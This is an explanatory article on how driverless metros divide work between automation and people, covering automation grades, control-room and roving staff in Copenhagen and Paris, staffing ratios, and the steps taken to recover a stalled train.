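# Human fallback on driverless metros: control centres, roving staff and what robot fleets can learn from them

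## What is an unattended metro, and what replaced the driver?

An unattended metro is an urban railway that carries passengers with no staff on its trains. Computers on board and beside the track start and stop the trains, work the doors and bring trains into and out of service, while people in a control centre watch the whole line. Engineers call this Grade of Automation 4, or GoA4, the highest grade on a scale that starts with a driver driving by sight. The first such line opened in Kobe, Japan, in 1981.

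Line 12 in Wuhan, central China, is a recent example. *Chinezii au inaugurat o linie circulară de metrou SF*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, describes a 59.9-kilometre underground loop, complete since 29 October 2026, on which six-car trains about 140 metres long run every four minutes at peak times. Each morning the software powers up a train, runs technical checks and sends it out of the depot. Nobody on board drives it, brakes it or turns it round at the end of a run, and at close of service it returns to the depot and shuts down. Control centre staff can take over remotely when necessary.

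With no driver on board, machines do some of the driver's former work and people based elsewhere do some of it. The railway industry has a standard list that shows how the tasks are divided.

### The grades, function by function

The list comes from IEC 62267, the international safety standard for automated urban railways. The standard divides train operation into twelve basic functions and assigns each one, at each grade of automation, to either operations staff or a technical system. The easiest place to read the list is *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, on running passenger trains without staff.

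| Function | GoA0: on sight | GoA1: non-automated | GoA2: semi-automated | GoA3: driverless | GoA4: unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | staff (points in system) | system | system | system | system |
| Safe distance between trains | staff | system | system | system | system |
| Safe speed | staff | staff, partly supervised by system | system | system | system |
| Acceleration and braking | staff | staff | staff | system | system |
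| Avoiding obstacles | staff | staff | staff | system | system |
| Avoiding people on the track | staff | staff | staff | system | system |
| Passenger doors | staff | staff | staff | staff or system | system |
| Preventing injury between cars, or between platform and train | staff | staff | staff | staff or system | system |
| Safe conditions for starting | staff | staff | staff | staff or system | system |
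| Putting trains into and out of service | staff | staff | staff | staff | system |
| Watching the condition of the train | staff | staff | staff | staff | system |
| Detecting and managing emergencies | staff | staff | staff | staff | system and/or control-centre staff |

At GoA0 the driver runs the train by sight, as on a tramway, and keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. At GoA1 the signalling system sets the route, keeps trains apart and partly supervises speed, and at GoA2 it takes full charge of speed. The largest jump comes at GoA3, where the system also drives the train and watches for obstacles, and the driver becomes an attendant who rides along, may operate the doors, and deals with trouble. At GoA4 trains run without an attendant.

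A line's grade of automation depends on more than its equipment. London's Docklands Light Railway is nominally GoA3 because its trains carry an attendant, but the Office of Rail and Road notes that its equipment would be capable of GoA4 if required.

The table oddly seems to leave acceleration and braking to staff at GoA2. The *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* from UITP, the international association of public transport, has a simpler table in which starting and stopping are already automatic at that grade and the driver only closes the doors and handles disruption. The British copy may contain a mistake, or the entry may refer only to responsibility, since a note under the British table defines it as the responsibility of staff and adds that technical systems may do the actual work. In Rzeczpospolita's *Autonomiczne metro w stolicy dopiero na linii M4*, Anna Bartoń of Warsaw Metro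 still counts starting, braking and closing the doors among the jobs of Warsaw's GoA2 drivers, who are supported by automatic systems and can step in when something goes wrong.

The bottom row, which matters most for what follows, covers train diagnostics, detecting fire, smoke and derailment, and handling emergency calls and evacuations. Staff do this work in every grade below GoA4. At GoA4 the entry changes to "S and/or staff in Operational Control Centre", where S is the technical system. This is the only entry in the GoA4 column that mentions people. The simpler UITP table describes operation during disruption at GoA4 only as "automatic", so someone who had seen only that table would conclude that a GoA4 line needs no staff when things go wrong.

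Read strictly, "and/or" would allow a line where software alone handled every emergency, but the Office of Rail and Road describes no such line in its guidance. It wants alarms to reach a controller, passengers to be able to speak to a controller, and an authorised person to decide whether a train may continue after certain kinds of stop. On many lines, controllers share the work with roving attendants, who patrol trains and stations and can drive the trains manually.

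### Protection, driving and supervision

Three layers of software do most of the physical work that drivers used to do and some of the work that signallers did.

Automatic train protection is the safety layer. It keeps trains apart and within the speed limit, and brakes any train that goes too fast or gets too close to another, whether a person or a computer is driving. Automatic train operation drives the train by applying power, following a speed profile and stopping at the right mark on the platform. Automatic train supervision manages the line as a whole, handling the timetable, the routes, the launching and withdrawal of trains, and the controllers' displays.

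To start a departure, the supervision layer calls for the train to leave and requests a route. The protection layer works out how much track ahead is clear and permits the train to run up to a certain point, which it moves forward as the train in front moves on. The driving layer then accelerates the train within that limit. If the train goes too fast or would run past the point, the protection layer brakes. A fault in the driving software should therefore cause a delay or a bad stop, and only rarely a collision, because the protection layer does not depend on that software.

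Automatic protection also came before automatic driving. In the UITP table, a GoA1 train has automatic protection with a human at the controls, and GoA2 adds automatic driving. By the time a railway considers removing the driver, a machine has been checking the train's speed and spacing for years. The same check normally stays in force when staff drive an unattended train by hand.

Most GoA4 lines now use communications-based train control, in which each train reports its position and receives permission to move by radio. UITP found it on 72% of GoA4 track at the end of 2018, and on 87% of the GoA4 track opened in the previous decade.

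### Replacing the driver's eyes

Watching the track ahead for hazards is harder to automate than driving the train. Metros have dealt with this mainly by keeping people and obstacles off the track.

UITP defines a metro as running on an exclusive right-of-way, so no road crosses it and no other traffic shares it. The track is most exposed at platforms, where thousands of people stand a step away from it. The usual protection is platform screen doors, a wall along the platform edge with doors that open together with the train's. At the end of 2018, 77% of stations on fully automated lines had them, as did 87% of the stations that had opened in the preceding ten years. The main alternative is a system that detects people on the track.

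The Office of Rail and Road also sets rules for the closed track. Operators must keep unauthorised people out, and the control centre must be alerted whenever anyone uses an official entrance. Workers may not routinely be near unattended trains. If controllers know or have good reason to suspect that a person is on the track, unattended running there must stop. After a line has stood idle for more than 24 hours, a train without passengers, or one with a driver, must travel the entire line to check that the way is clear before unattended passenger service resumes.

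Wuhan's trains also monitor the track ahead with sensors and image analysis, and Tianjin's Line 8, which opened on 28 November 2026, has an active obstacle-detection system, according to *全自动无人驾驶地铁加速普及*, the Chinese technology site IT之家's account of a Xinhua report. Britain's regulator asks for such detection only where safety needs it and "so far as is reasonably practicable", with a range that increases with the train's speed so that braking can begin early enough. It attaches no comparable qualification to closed doors or the spacing of trains. The fence therefore seems to be the main protection and the forward sensor a backup, which will matter a good deal for machines that have no fence.

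Drivers also did things that nobody wrote down as functions. The Office of Rail and Road mentions noticing track defects, failing infrastructure or severe weather, and responding to how people behave. It expects whatever replaces the driver to do at least as well, and the replacement is mostly equipment that reports to a controller. Every carriage must have a two-way voice link to the control centre, and the train must raise an alarm automatically if that link fails in any carriage. When a passenger pulls an emergency handle or a fire alarm goes off, the controller's screen must immediately show pictures from the relevant camera. Other sensors report slippery rails. Controllers now do some of the watching that drivers did, but they rely on the system to show them the right picture in time.

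### Why a stopped train counts as safe

All of this depends on metro trains having what engineers call a safe state. A train that is stopped with its brakes on, while the protection system keeps other trains away, is in no immediate danger. Designers can therefore resolve nearly every doubt by having the train stop or stay stopped.

The Office of Rail and Road's starting rules follow that logic. An unattended train needs more than permission from the signalling to enter service. The on-board equipment must also positively confirm that it is safe to move, and a missing confirmation counts as a refusal. Sensors must show that all the outside doors are closed and locked, and there must be no active emergency alarm or maintenance restriction on the train. If a train stops between stations and cannot produce the confirmation within a set time, it counts as "failed in service" and staff begin the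 recovery procedure.

A derailment, an obstacle or a door that somebody forces open must also trigger the brakes automatically. If something blocks a door, the regulator forbids any reset, by software or by a person, that would let the train move. If the designers have followed this guidance, a controller cannot send off a train with a coat caught in its door.

Under the guidance, an alarm raised by a passenger between stations goes to the controllers. Instead of stopping the train immediately, they direct it to halt at the next suitable point or station, where help can reach it. No train may enter a stretch with a known fire unless an authorised person has decided that it can do so safely.

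A stopped train also becomes a bigger problem the longer it stands. The Office of Rail and Road wants a ready evacuation plan for every part of a line, one that avoids leaving passengers on a motionless train for extended periods, and voice links that keep working for as long as the worst foreseeable incident would last. Stopping is the safe state because it gives staff time to respond, but it leaves passengers short of their destination and blocks the train behind.

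### From Kobe to the present

*Le tour du monde des métros automatiques*, a survey by the French trade magazine Ville, Rail & Transports, traces unattended metros back to Kobe in 1981 and Lille's VAL system, which opened in 1983. These early lines used small trains. In 1998 Paris opened Line 14, which its operator, RATP Group, calls the world's first high-capacity line to run fully automated with no staff on board. Copenhagen's metro followed in 2002 and Singapore's North East Line in 2003.

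Operators have also converted existing lines to unattended running, which is harder than building new ones because passengers keep using the line during the work. Nuremberg completed a conversion in 2009. Paris finished converting Line 1, its oldest and busiest, in 2012 and Line 4 in 2023. UITP expected conversions to make up less than 7% of the growth in unattended metros in the decade after 2018, because of the difficulty of automating a line in use.

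Rail UK, using UITP's figures, reported that GoA4 lines took 29 years to reach a combined 500 km but only eight more to pass 1,000 km, in March 2018, when Shanghai's Pujiang line opened. Ramón Malla, who then chaired UITP's automation observatory, said that no city with an automated line had ever gone back to conventional operation. He worked for the Barcelona metro and had an interest in saying so, but a single counterexample would have disproved the claim.

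The current length of GoA4 track is uncertain, because two published counts for 2023 differ by almost 600 km. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*, reporting a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, gives 1,686 km, or 9% of all metro track. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) gives 2,279 km at the end of that year, or 11%, spread over 60 cities, up from 13 cities in 2000. Neither publication explains the gap. An earlier cut-off date cannot account for it, because UITP's own yearly series had already passed 1,686 km by 2021. The two counts probably differ in what they treat as a metro, since their percentages also imply different totals for the world's metros (roughly 18,700 km and 20,453 km). UITP also revises its past figures, and its newer series lowers the 2018 length from 1,026 km to 953 km.

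The worldwide figure cited for 2026 is "exceeding 2,300 km", from *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a study by RATP Dev, the Paris operator's international arm. This is almost certainly too low. The study's regional map for 2025 gives China 1,000 km, but *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), the half-yearly bulletin of the China Association of Metros (中国城市轨道交通协会), lists 1,925 km of GoA4 line in mainland China on 30 June 2026. Only about 90 km of that opened in 2026, so China must already have had more than 1,800 km at the end of 2025.

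Replacing RATP Dev's number with the association's, and keeping the other regions unchanged, brings the world total to about 3,300 km. This total is rough because the two sources use different definitions, with the Chinese bulletin covering all urban rail, including monorails and suburban lines. Even so, it is close to the 3,400 km that UITP and Roland Berger expected for 2030. Fully automated lines, all at GoA4, made up 45% of the urban rail that mainland China opened in the first half of 2026.

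## Who still works on a driverless line, and what do they do?

A driverless line still employs a few hundred people. Cox (2014), in *Copenhagen Metro*, counted about 90 stewards, roughly as many technicians and about 30 control-room staff on Copenhagen's metro, which then had 34 trains. That is more than six people per train. Chris Cox worked for Metroselskabet, the publicly owned company that built the metro, and managed its contract with the private operator, Metro Service.

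Apart from the technicians, these people work either in the control room, where they can see the whole line but can't physically touch any of it, or out on the line, where they can open a door or drive a train but see only what is in front of them. Most of how the work is organised follows from this difference.

### The control room

Copenhagen's trains run all night, so its control rooms never close. According to Metro Service's *The control room makes the trains run*, the staff there are traffic controllers, passenger information operators and a control room supervisor. In 2014 at least five of them were on duty in the morning and afternoon peaks.

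Traffic controllers, whom Metro Service also calls train dispatchers, follow the trains and stations on screens and change the service when the plan no longer fits, for instance by adding or withdrawing trains. They can also send trains in both directions over a single track, about 15 minutes apart, while technicians work on the other one. Cox thought this change was much easier without drivers.

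A controller can request a route but cannot override the automatic protection system, and must also follow the British regulator's rules on blocked doors and known fires. Metro Service trains its dispatchers for 24 weeks, its longest course for any operating job on the metro.

Those limits matter because controllers are under some pressure to keep trains moving. Every day a computer in Copenhagen compares actual and planned service in three-minute intervals, and the operator's contract rewards good results. The score was above 98.5% in 2014. According to Metroselskabet's *Future Operation and Maintenance of Copenhagen Metro Sent Out for Tender*, 99.3% of departures went as planned in 2025, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

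Passenger information operators talk to the people on the trains. Metro Service's *Passenger Information Operator* lists announcements, information screens and digital media as their first duties, but they also answer calls from the call points in trains and stations, and watch the track, the stations and some of the technical equipment. When something goes wrong on a train with no crew, an operator is often the first person a passenger hears. The job description doesn't include moving trains, so an operator who hears about smoke has to report it to the controller.

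Metro Service lists the training for this job as three months in the job description but six weeks on its careers site. Either way, the course is much shorter than the controller's.

Live video helps operators on these calls tell a fainting passenger from a child playing with the button. According to Siemens' *Paris ligne 14*, a data sheet from the supplier of that line's automation, Paris control-room staff can see live video of the scene when a passenger calls from any train in service.

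Copenhagen's list has no power controller. Somebody still has to watch the electricity supply, since a section without current strands every train on it, and be able to cut the current before passengers walk beside a live rail. Large networks often give this work to a separate person, who can switch sections off and on but cannot command trains. In Lyon's control room, which also runs driverless lines, operators move between computer applications for energy management, traffic, passenger information, video and radio, according to The Agility Effect.

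The control room supervisor, called the duty manager on other railways, is in charge of the shift. Copenhagen also has a more senior post, the *Betriebsleiter*, which in German practice is the named person responsible for safe operation. The title is German because Denmark had no suitable rules when it built its first driverless railway, so the project adopted the German light-rail standard. Metroselskabet's *The operation and maintenance of the Metro is handled by Metro Service* still lists one of the operator's directors under that title.

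### Stewards and the ten-minute target

Stewards, Copenhagen's roving attendants, are the operator's largest group of employees, according to Metroselskabet. Passengers mostly see them doing customer service, such as checking tickets, giving directions and tidying. But Metro Service also trains them to carry out minor technical tasks, drive trains and control crowds during disruption, and its *Working as a Metro Steward* lists first aid and evacuating passengers among their duties.

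New stewards take a course of 10 to 12 weeks with tests along the way. Metro Service lists seven subjects, including driving, railway safety, ticketing, violence prevention and several kinds of service training. Candidates also need medical authorisation from the Danish rail authority. The law requires health approval for both stewards and technicians, according to Metro Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so the state treats stewards, who also check tickets, as safety workers.

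A steward who takes over a train controls only that train. The steward cannot see what the other trains are doing and depends on the controller for that information.

In 2014 each steward patrolled a section of line for the shift, usually about three stations. Cox gave a planning target of less than ten minutes for a steward to reach any incident, but published no record of how often stewards met it.

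The target is harder to meet than it sounds. Copenhagen then had 22 stations on 21 kilometres of line, so a section of three stations was about three kilometres long, and a person walks some 800 metres in ten minutes. A steward at one end of a section could not have walked to a train stopped at the other end in time, and would have had to ride part of the way on another train, behind the one blocking the line. Meeting the target therefore depends on where stewards are, and Cox called it essential that they do not gather in one place.

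Shift changes are the riskiest time. Stewards on the two older lines check in and put on their uniforms at the control and maintenance centre, which Metro Service says is between Ørestad and Vestamager stations, towards one end of the network. Unless the old shift stays out until the new one has spread along the line, the far stations have no stewards. Cox singled out shift changes as the time when careful spacing is critical.

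When the Copenhagen metro opened in 2002, stewards rode on the trains so that passengers could be confident of a quick recovery from failures. Extra staff called guides handled customer service, which left the stewards free for technical work. As the trains became more reliable, the metro needed fewer guides, and repeated reviews of staff performance eventually led to the patrol sections. The metro let staff work farther from the trains only after failures had become less common, and anyone adopting the ten-minute target should follow the same order.

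The number of stewards has followed the size of the network only loosely. METRO Magazine reported nearly 100 in February 2007, before the airport extension opened, and Cox's figure seven years later was slightly lower, even though the line was longer. Then the city built a second pair of lines, and Metro Service's *We are looking to hire 250 colleagues in 2018/19* (2018) listed openings for 100 new stewards. The operator's steward page from about 2019 gave a total of around 140, with 60 more to be hired that year.

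Current totals are less informative because they include light-rail drivers, technicians and office staff. Metro Service had 876 employees in 2025, up from 716 a year earlier, and the light rail accounts for much of the growth. Each of the two pairs of metro lines now has its own control room. Stewards still work around the clock, and the operator also keeps staff at three of the larger stations, Nørreport, Kongens Nytorv and Christianshavn.

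### Technicians

As Cox pointed out, the metro depends more heavily on reliable trains when it has no staff on board, because every failure that needs a person on site causes a delay while that person travels there. Much of the staff's work therefore goes into preventing failures. In 2014 there were about as many technicians as stewards.

Metro Service divides maintenance work by equipment. One group repairs trains in the workshop, another looks after signalling, points and the automatic doors at stations, and a third inspects the track, usually at night. Another department services the radios and other links between the control room, the stewards and the technicians. Metro Service's *Working as a metro technician* also lists high-voltage specialists and people who look after lifts, escalators and pumps.

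Technicians can take equipment apart, whereas controllers and stewards may do only minor tasks of this kind. Technicians have no authority over the timetable, and they need controllers to keep trains away from them.

The whole human fallback depends on the radio department's equipment, because a steward who cannot hear the control room is of limited use, even close to a stopped train. By 2014, new buildings along the above-ground stretch had weakened the radio signal to stewards and trains, and Metroselskabet was upgrading the network.

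### Paris Line 14 combines the jobs

Copenhagen assigns control-room work and line work to different staff, while Paris chose to give both to the same people. Dunant (2008), then director of Paris's line 14, said in his talk *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14* that the line had about 290 staff for nine stations and 450,000 passengers a day.

A control room shift needed a principal supervisor, who was fully responsible for running the line, and one or two assistants, who were former metro drivers. RATP, the operator, had offered drivers from other lines a promotion to supervisor, partly to make a driverless line acceptable in a company where drivers mattered a great deal. The drivers also brought railway experience. Dunant recalled that the engineers could not get the trains to run smoothly during testing, and that most of the problems were gone within days of the former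 drivers reaching the control room. He joined RATP in 2003, years after those tests, so this is a proud manager's second-hand account, but people who had driven trains could plausibly have noticed things that software engineers did not.

Supervisors alternated, several days at a time, between the control room and the line, where they managed station staff. If a train broke down, the nearest supervisor went through the tunnel to drive it by hand. Colleagues called these supervisors *galopeurs* (gallopers), and there were unofficial records for the fastest run to a stranded train. The rotation was intended to prevent boredom, but it also meant that whoever reached the train knew what the people in the control room could see.

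Dunant calculated that keeping two or three supervisors on duty required 20 to 25 on the payroll, after allowing for all the shifts and for absences. That is eight to ten employees for each person on duty. Staffing the second job, out on the line, roughly doubled the total to about 45. Copenhagen had 30 control-room staff to fill five positions at peak times, or six per position. If Copenhagen's 90 stewards also needed six to ten employees for each person on duty, between nine and 15 would have been out on the line at a time, enough to cover seven or eight patrol sections with a few people to spare.

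Line 14 also put operations and maintenance under one manager, while every other Paris metro line at the time kept them in separate hierarchies. Dunant thought this separation slowed repairs, especially to station equipment such as escalators. On Line 14, each shift's operating and maintenance staff met at Gare de Lyon for a joint briefing. Because the station is near the middle of the nine-kilometre line, staff setting off from there were never far from any train.

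A small team is vulnerable to a strike by most of its members. During the 2007 strikes, journalists explained that Line 14 kept running because it was automatic, which annoyed Dunant. He said a handful of absent supervisors could be replaced from the other 40, but the line would stop if nearly all of them went on strike, as had happened on other automated networks. No Line 14 supervisor went on strike that year. If nearly all of them had, managers might have tried to run the control room themselves, which Dunant hoped would never happen.

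### Staff on every train, by choice

Some lines that could run trains without staff still put an employee on each one. Researchers at Imperial College London found this while comparing driverless metros for the Community of Metros, an international benchmarking group of operators. The standard grades of automation are based on the assumption that any staff on board are needed to run the train, as on the Docklands Light Railway, where attendants close the doors. The researchers used the term "Attended GoA4" for lines that met the full GoA4 specification but had attendants on all trains for other purposes, such as customer service.

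The label matters to anyone using metros as evidence about unattended machines. An attendant who is there to answer questions can also start dealing with a stopped train in seconds instead of ten minutes. Good reliability figures from an attended line therefore show less about how a line runs without staff on board, and kilometre counts of GoA4 track do not separate attended lines from unattended ones. Copenhagen's first months were close to Attended GoA4, although its stewards rode the trains specifically to recover them.

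The Imperial team also grouped lines by staffing model and worked out the staffing levels for each model. The public summary does not list the models, but Copenhagen and Paris provide three examples between them: attendants on the trains, patrols over fixed sections, and supervisors who alternate between the control room and the line. The researchers divided the total number of operating staff by the number of stations and trains in service, so that a line would not look inefficient merely because it was long or busy.

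Published evidence is still limited. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* gathered data on 23 lines through questionnaires and interviews, and noted that there was little evidence on how automation affected cost and service quality. Operators were still sharing their experience a decade later. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, which drew on a workshop in Madrid in March 2025, covers staffing and emergency management.

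### How many trains can one controller handle?

Planners of machine fleets often ask how many vehicles one person can supervise, a figure that is easy to calculate for metros but not very useful.

| | Copenhagen, 2014 | Paris Line 14, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Stations | 22 | 9 |
| Trains | 34 in the fleet | about 16 running at peak (calculated) |
| People in the control room at peak | at least 5 | 2 or 3 |
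| People who could go and drive a stopped train | about 90 stewards | about 45 supervisors, some of them on control-room duty |
| Operating and technical staff | about 210 | about 290 |
| Trains per person in the control room | up to 7 | 5 to 8 |

The Paris train count is an estimate. Siemens gives an average speed of 40 km/h, at which a round trip on a nine-kilometre line takes 27 minutes. Running a train every 100 seconds therefore requires about 16 trains, plus any waiting at the ends.

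The two lines have similar numbers of trains per controller in the bottom row, but Copenhagen's five people included information operators and a supervisor. If only two of the five were dispatching trains, counting just those two would give 17 trains each instead of seven. The ratio also leaves out everybody outside the control room. Copenhagen could have dismissed all 90 stewards without changing its ratio, but it would then have had nobody to move a train that failed in a tunnel.

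You also can't judge how busy the control room is from the number of trains. According to Dunant, Line 14 largely ran itself outside the peaks, but the control room was always busy because of the number of tasks and the volume of passengers. Passengers need more from a controller than a properly running train does.

The metro in Lille, in northern France, offers a rough way to put numbers on this. Codra (2021), which supplied control software there, gives three operators available seven days a week and 700 calls handled a day. The network has 143 trains, according to Pass Pass' *Ilévia (MEL)*, so the ratio would be 48 trains per operator. Suppose that these three people answer all the calls and are all on duty for the whole service day, which lasts a little over 19 hours. A call then arrives about every 100 seconds. The share of their time that goes on calls is

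calls per day × minutes per call ÷ (operators × minutes in the service day).

If a call takes two minutes, that is 1,400 minutes of work out of about 3,460, or 40%. If it takes four minutes, the share is 81%, and some callers would have to wait because calls bunch together at busy times. The calculation does not use the number of trains. It is only an illustration, since Codra is a supplier advertising a project and some of the calls may come from people stuck at the network's 600 ticket gates. But it shows that the length of a call can matter more than the size of the fleet.

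Equipment also affects controllers' workload. Copenhagen's above-ground stations had sensors that stopped trains if someone strayed onto the track, but they were so sensitive that false alarms disrupted the service. In 2014 Metroselskabet was replacing them with platform gates at 12 stations. The gates eliminate the stops triggered by the sensors without changing the number of trains per controller. In Lyon, control room staff often had to switch between applications that had accumulated over the years, and the operating company began a project to modernise them.

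A more useful measure than trains per controller would include how often trains and passengers need a person, how long each case takes and how many cases happen at once, since a control room is most likely to be overwhelmed when cases overlap. It would also include the time staff take to reach a train, which Copenhagen's ten-minute target covers.

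## What happens when a driverless train stops and cannot restart itself?

When a driverless train stops and its software cannot restart it, staff first try commands from the control centre, which take a few minutes and leave the passengers in their seats. If those fail, staff work through a series of other remedies, the last of which is walking everybody out along the track. The later remedies need more people at the train and close more of the line, so operators normally try the quicker ones first.

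The rules below come mainly from the Office of Rail and Road. Much of the practice comes from Singapore, where ministers answer to parliament for individual breakdowns, often with times to the minute. The Land Transport Authority's *Rail Reliability Taskforce Report* (2025) also reviews how the city's railways recover stalled trains. The authority oversees those railways, and it produced the report with the two operating companies, SMRT and SBS Transit, after 15 disruptions in three months. Combining the British rules with Singapore's practice gives roughly this order:

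| Step | Who decides | What has to be established first | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Protection system, with no person involved | Nothing; a missing confirmation is enough | Down to zero |
| Alarm and camera view | Controller | Where the train is and what the camera shows | Depends on the alarm |
| Diagnosis | Controllers and technicians | Whether the train can confirm in time that it is safe to move | Standing still |
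| Remote reset | A person authorised to decide | Cause found, cause resolved, safe to go on; doors closed and locked | Normal |
| "Limp home" running | Controllers, under a plan agreed in advance | That the train can still move and the way is clear | Reduced |
| Manual takeover | Control centre, which sends an attendant | A working console and a view of the track | A preset maximum |
| Rescue train or battery | Control centre | For a rescue train, that its driver knows what lies ahead | No figure in the British rules |
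| Evacuation between stations | Operator | Power off, other trains stopped, this train unable to move | Walking pace |

Staff can skip steps. A fire may justify evacuating immediately, and if the train has no traction power, neither a reset nor an attendant at the console can move it.

### The stop and the alarm

The train often stops automatically. If its signalling equipment develops a fault, the protection system applies the emergency brakes, and the train cannot move automatically again until staff have checked the signalling and cleared the fault. A fault in the equipment that detects hazards therefore stops a train even when there is no hazard. On 1 September 2025, a train on Singapore's driverless Circle Line stalled between two stations because the insulation had failed on a cable to its obstacle detector, according to the list of disruptions on Land Transport Guru, a Singapore transport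 site. Another train had to haul it out.

Some serious faults don't require an immediate stop. Under the British rules, the train automatically alerts the control centre to any safety-critical fault, and controllers choose whether to withdraw the train at the next opportunity or stop it at once and arrange a rescue. They need written procedures for that choice, because stopping the train in a tunnel may be the worse option.

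The response to a passenger alarm similarly depends on where the train is. If someone sets off an alarm when no train is at the platform, the next train has to come in slowly enough for its obstacle detector to stop it before it hits anything. If a train is standing at the platform, it stays there until a controller overrides or resets the alarm. If a train is pulling out and any part of it is still alongside the platform, it brakes automatically, even if it will stop beyond the platform's end. Once the whole train has left the platform, it continues to the next suitable stopping point, as the controllers direct.

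This is presumably because different emergencies are likely in each place. At a platform, someone may be caught in a door or may have fallen beside the train, and would be hurt if it moved. Between stations, illness or a fight is more likely, and stopping in the tunnel would delay help.

The automatic response therefore covers only a short time. A 140-metre train, like those on Wuhan's Line 12, takes about 17 seconds to clear the platform if it accelerates at one metre per second squared, a typical rate for a metro. A passenger who sees a trapped coat and reaches the handle after 20 seconds depends on a controller to interpret the camera picture.

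### Diagnosis and remote reset

While a stopped train still has time to confirm that it is safe to move, staff try to identify the fault, because it determines which remedies can work. Singapore's general rule is to halt the service and assess the cause before trying anything else. The Land Transport Authority describes the first minutes as very uncertain for everyone, as technicians diagnose the fault from whatever information they have and station staff deal with growing crowds.

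Finding the fault can take longer than passengers can be kept waiting. On 20 October 2002, the day after Copenhagen's metro opened, a train stopped in a tunnel and technicians could not locate the fault. After 20 minutes the operator had nearly 300 people walk to the next station along an emergency walkway, according to The Baltic Times' *Day-old Danish metro system grinds to a halt* (2002). Copenhagen's trains carried stewards at the time, so having staff on board evidently did not guarantee a quick restart.

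If the cause is minor or already gone, someone can reset the system and let the automation resume. The Office of Rail and Road allows only a competent, authorised person to let a train continue after an obstacle detector has stopped it. That person must first record the suspected cause, how staff resolved it and that it is safe to go on. The same record is required when a door has repeatedly failed to close or passengers have forced one open.

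The rules don't require this person to be at the train. A controller could decide from a camera picture, but has to write down how the cause was resolved. If the detector had just hit something, "nothing visible on camera" would be a weak explanation, and the controller would probably have to send somebody to look. The remote reset would then take as long as a visit.

Controllers can judge what the evidence means after an obstacle stop, but they have no such discretion when a door is not confirmed closed. No reset may let a train move while something blocks a door. The door reopens and tries to close again, up to a number of attempts set in advance by the operator. After that, the doors stay open, the control centre receives an alarm, and an authorised person can restart only the closing process.

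### What a ten-minute wait costs

Once a reset is ruled out, someone usually has to travel to the train, and the line fills up behind it. Suppose that trains run every two minutes and one stands still for ten, the limit that Cox gave for a Copenhagen steward to arrive. The trains due at that spot two, four, six, eight and ten minutes later all have to wait:

trains held = minutes stopped ÷ minutes between trains = 10 ÷ 2 = 5.

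The delay continues after the stalled train moves off. If a train stops for ten minutes and the trains behind it can then run 90 seconds apart instead of the usual 120, each is half a minute less late than the one ahead, and the twentieth train behind is the first to run on time. The delays of the stalled train and the 19 late trains behind it add up to 105 train-minutes. The total is about 28 for a five-minute stop and 410 for a 20-minute stop. Doubling the length of the stop roughly quadruples the total delay, because more trains run late and each is later. On a line that already runs trains as close together as the signalling allows, trains cannot catch up, and the delay lasts until controllers take some out of service or the peak ends.

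A recent incident in Bengaluru fits the first calculation, although the line has drivers. *A 'chain' reaction* (Deccan Herald, 2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 a passenger's metal chain lodged in a door guideway, which held a train at Cubbon Park station for 17 minutes and delayed at least five following services. Peak trains there run three to four minutes apart, according to The New Indian Express' *Technical fault halts Bengaluru Metro Purple Line services*, so the formula gives between four and six delayed trains. A reset from the control room could not have helped because someone had to remove the chain.

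Controllers can reduce disruption for people farther up the line by turning trains back before the blockage or running a shuttle on the other track, but this does not help those on the stalled train or on a train caught directly behind it.

### Slow running and manual driving

The British rules require the track owner and the train operator to agree a plan in advance for a stalled train, a loss of power or a failed control system. The plan must allow either for the train to switch to a "limp home" configuration, or for staff to make the train and the way to it safe and then go and recover or evacuate it.

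The Office of Rail and Road gives no speed for limping home. Its nearest equivalent is a rule that the first automatic train through a section closed after an incident must run slowly enough for its obstacle detector to stop it short of anything on the track. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at one metre per second squared, a train needs about 250 metres to stop from 80 km/h, about 60 from 40 km/h and 12.5 from 18 km/h. A sensor or a person who can see only a short way down a tunnel can therefore protect only a slow train.

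Sometimes the fault is in the track. When a set of points fails, staff in Singapore can hold the rails in place with a portable clamp so that trains can pass at very low speed. The taskforce looked at practice in Hong Kong and Taipei and concluded that trains could safely go faster over clamped points, though still below normal speed.

If the train can move but its automation cannot drive it, an attendant boards and takes over. The attendant must be authorised and competent, use a console with a view of the track ahead, and keep below a preset maximum speed. On 29 May 2019, within days of the Sydney metro's opening, a train stopped communicating with the control system between Epping and Cherrybrook. A staff member known as a customer journey coordinator drove it to Cherrybrook, according to The Guardian's *Sydney metro* (2019). The passengers stayed on board and continued to the end of the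 line.

The protection system normally stays active during manual driving. Under Metro Trains Sydney's safety rule for staff, *Communications Based Train Control (CBTC) systems* (2025), a target speed on the console is the permission to proceed in both unattended running and PM (presumably protected manual) mode.

Staff kept trains running on Singapore's North East Line by driving them manually after a signalling fault on 10 February 2025. The Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions* (2025) says the fault occurred near Buangkok station at about 6.08 am and left the system unable to control the trains automatically. Staff drove at lower speed, so fewer trains ran and journeys took longer. At 6.55, SBS Transit started free buses along much of the line. Its engineers replaced a faulty electronic card and had the signalling working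 again at about 8.00, after which normal service gradually returned.

The repair took almost two hours. Manual driving did not shorten it, but it kept passengers moving, though slowly, and nobody had to walk along the track. It also let the engineers work without a trainload of people waiting in a tunnel.

Without a spare card for the repair, the line would have stayed on manual driving for much longer. Maintenance checks had given no warning that the card would fail, and the taskforce notes that Singapore's operators have had to send failed cards abroad to the manufacturer for repair, using spares in the meantime. Manual driving takes one qualified person per train, which becomes a problem when a fault affects the whole line.

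Staff may be unable to use this method if the fault is in the train's protection equipment, because the brakes stay on. The taskforce therefore proposed studying a bypass that would let staff drive the train to the next station without signalling protection, at no more than 18 km/h. Hong Kong, Taipei and Guangzhou already have this feature. Singapore was still studying it in February 2026, according to the Land Transport Authority's *LTA and Rail Operators Will Progressively Implement Rail Reliability Taskforce Recommendations* (2026).

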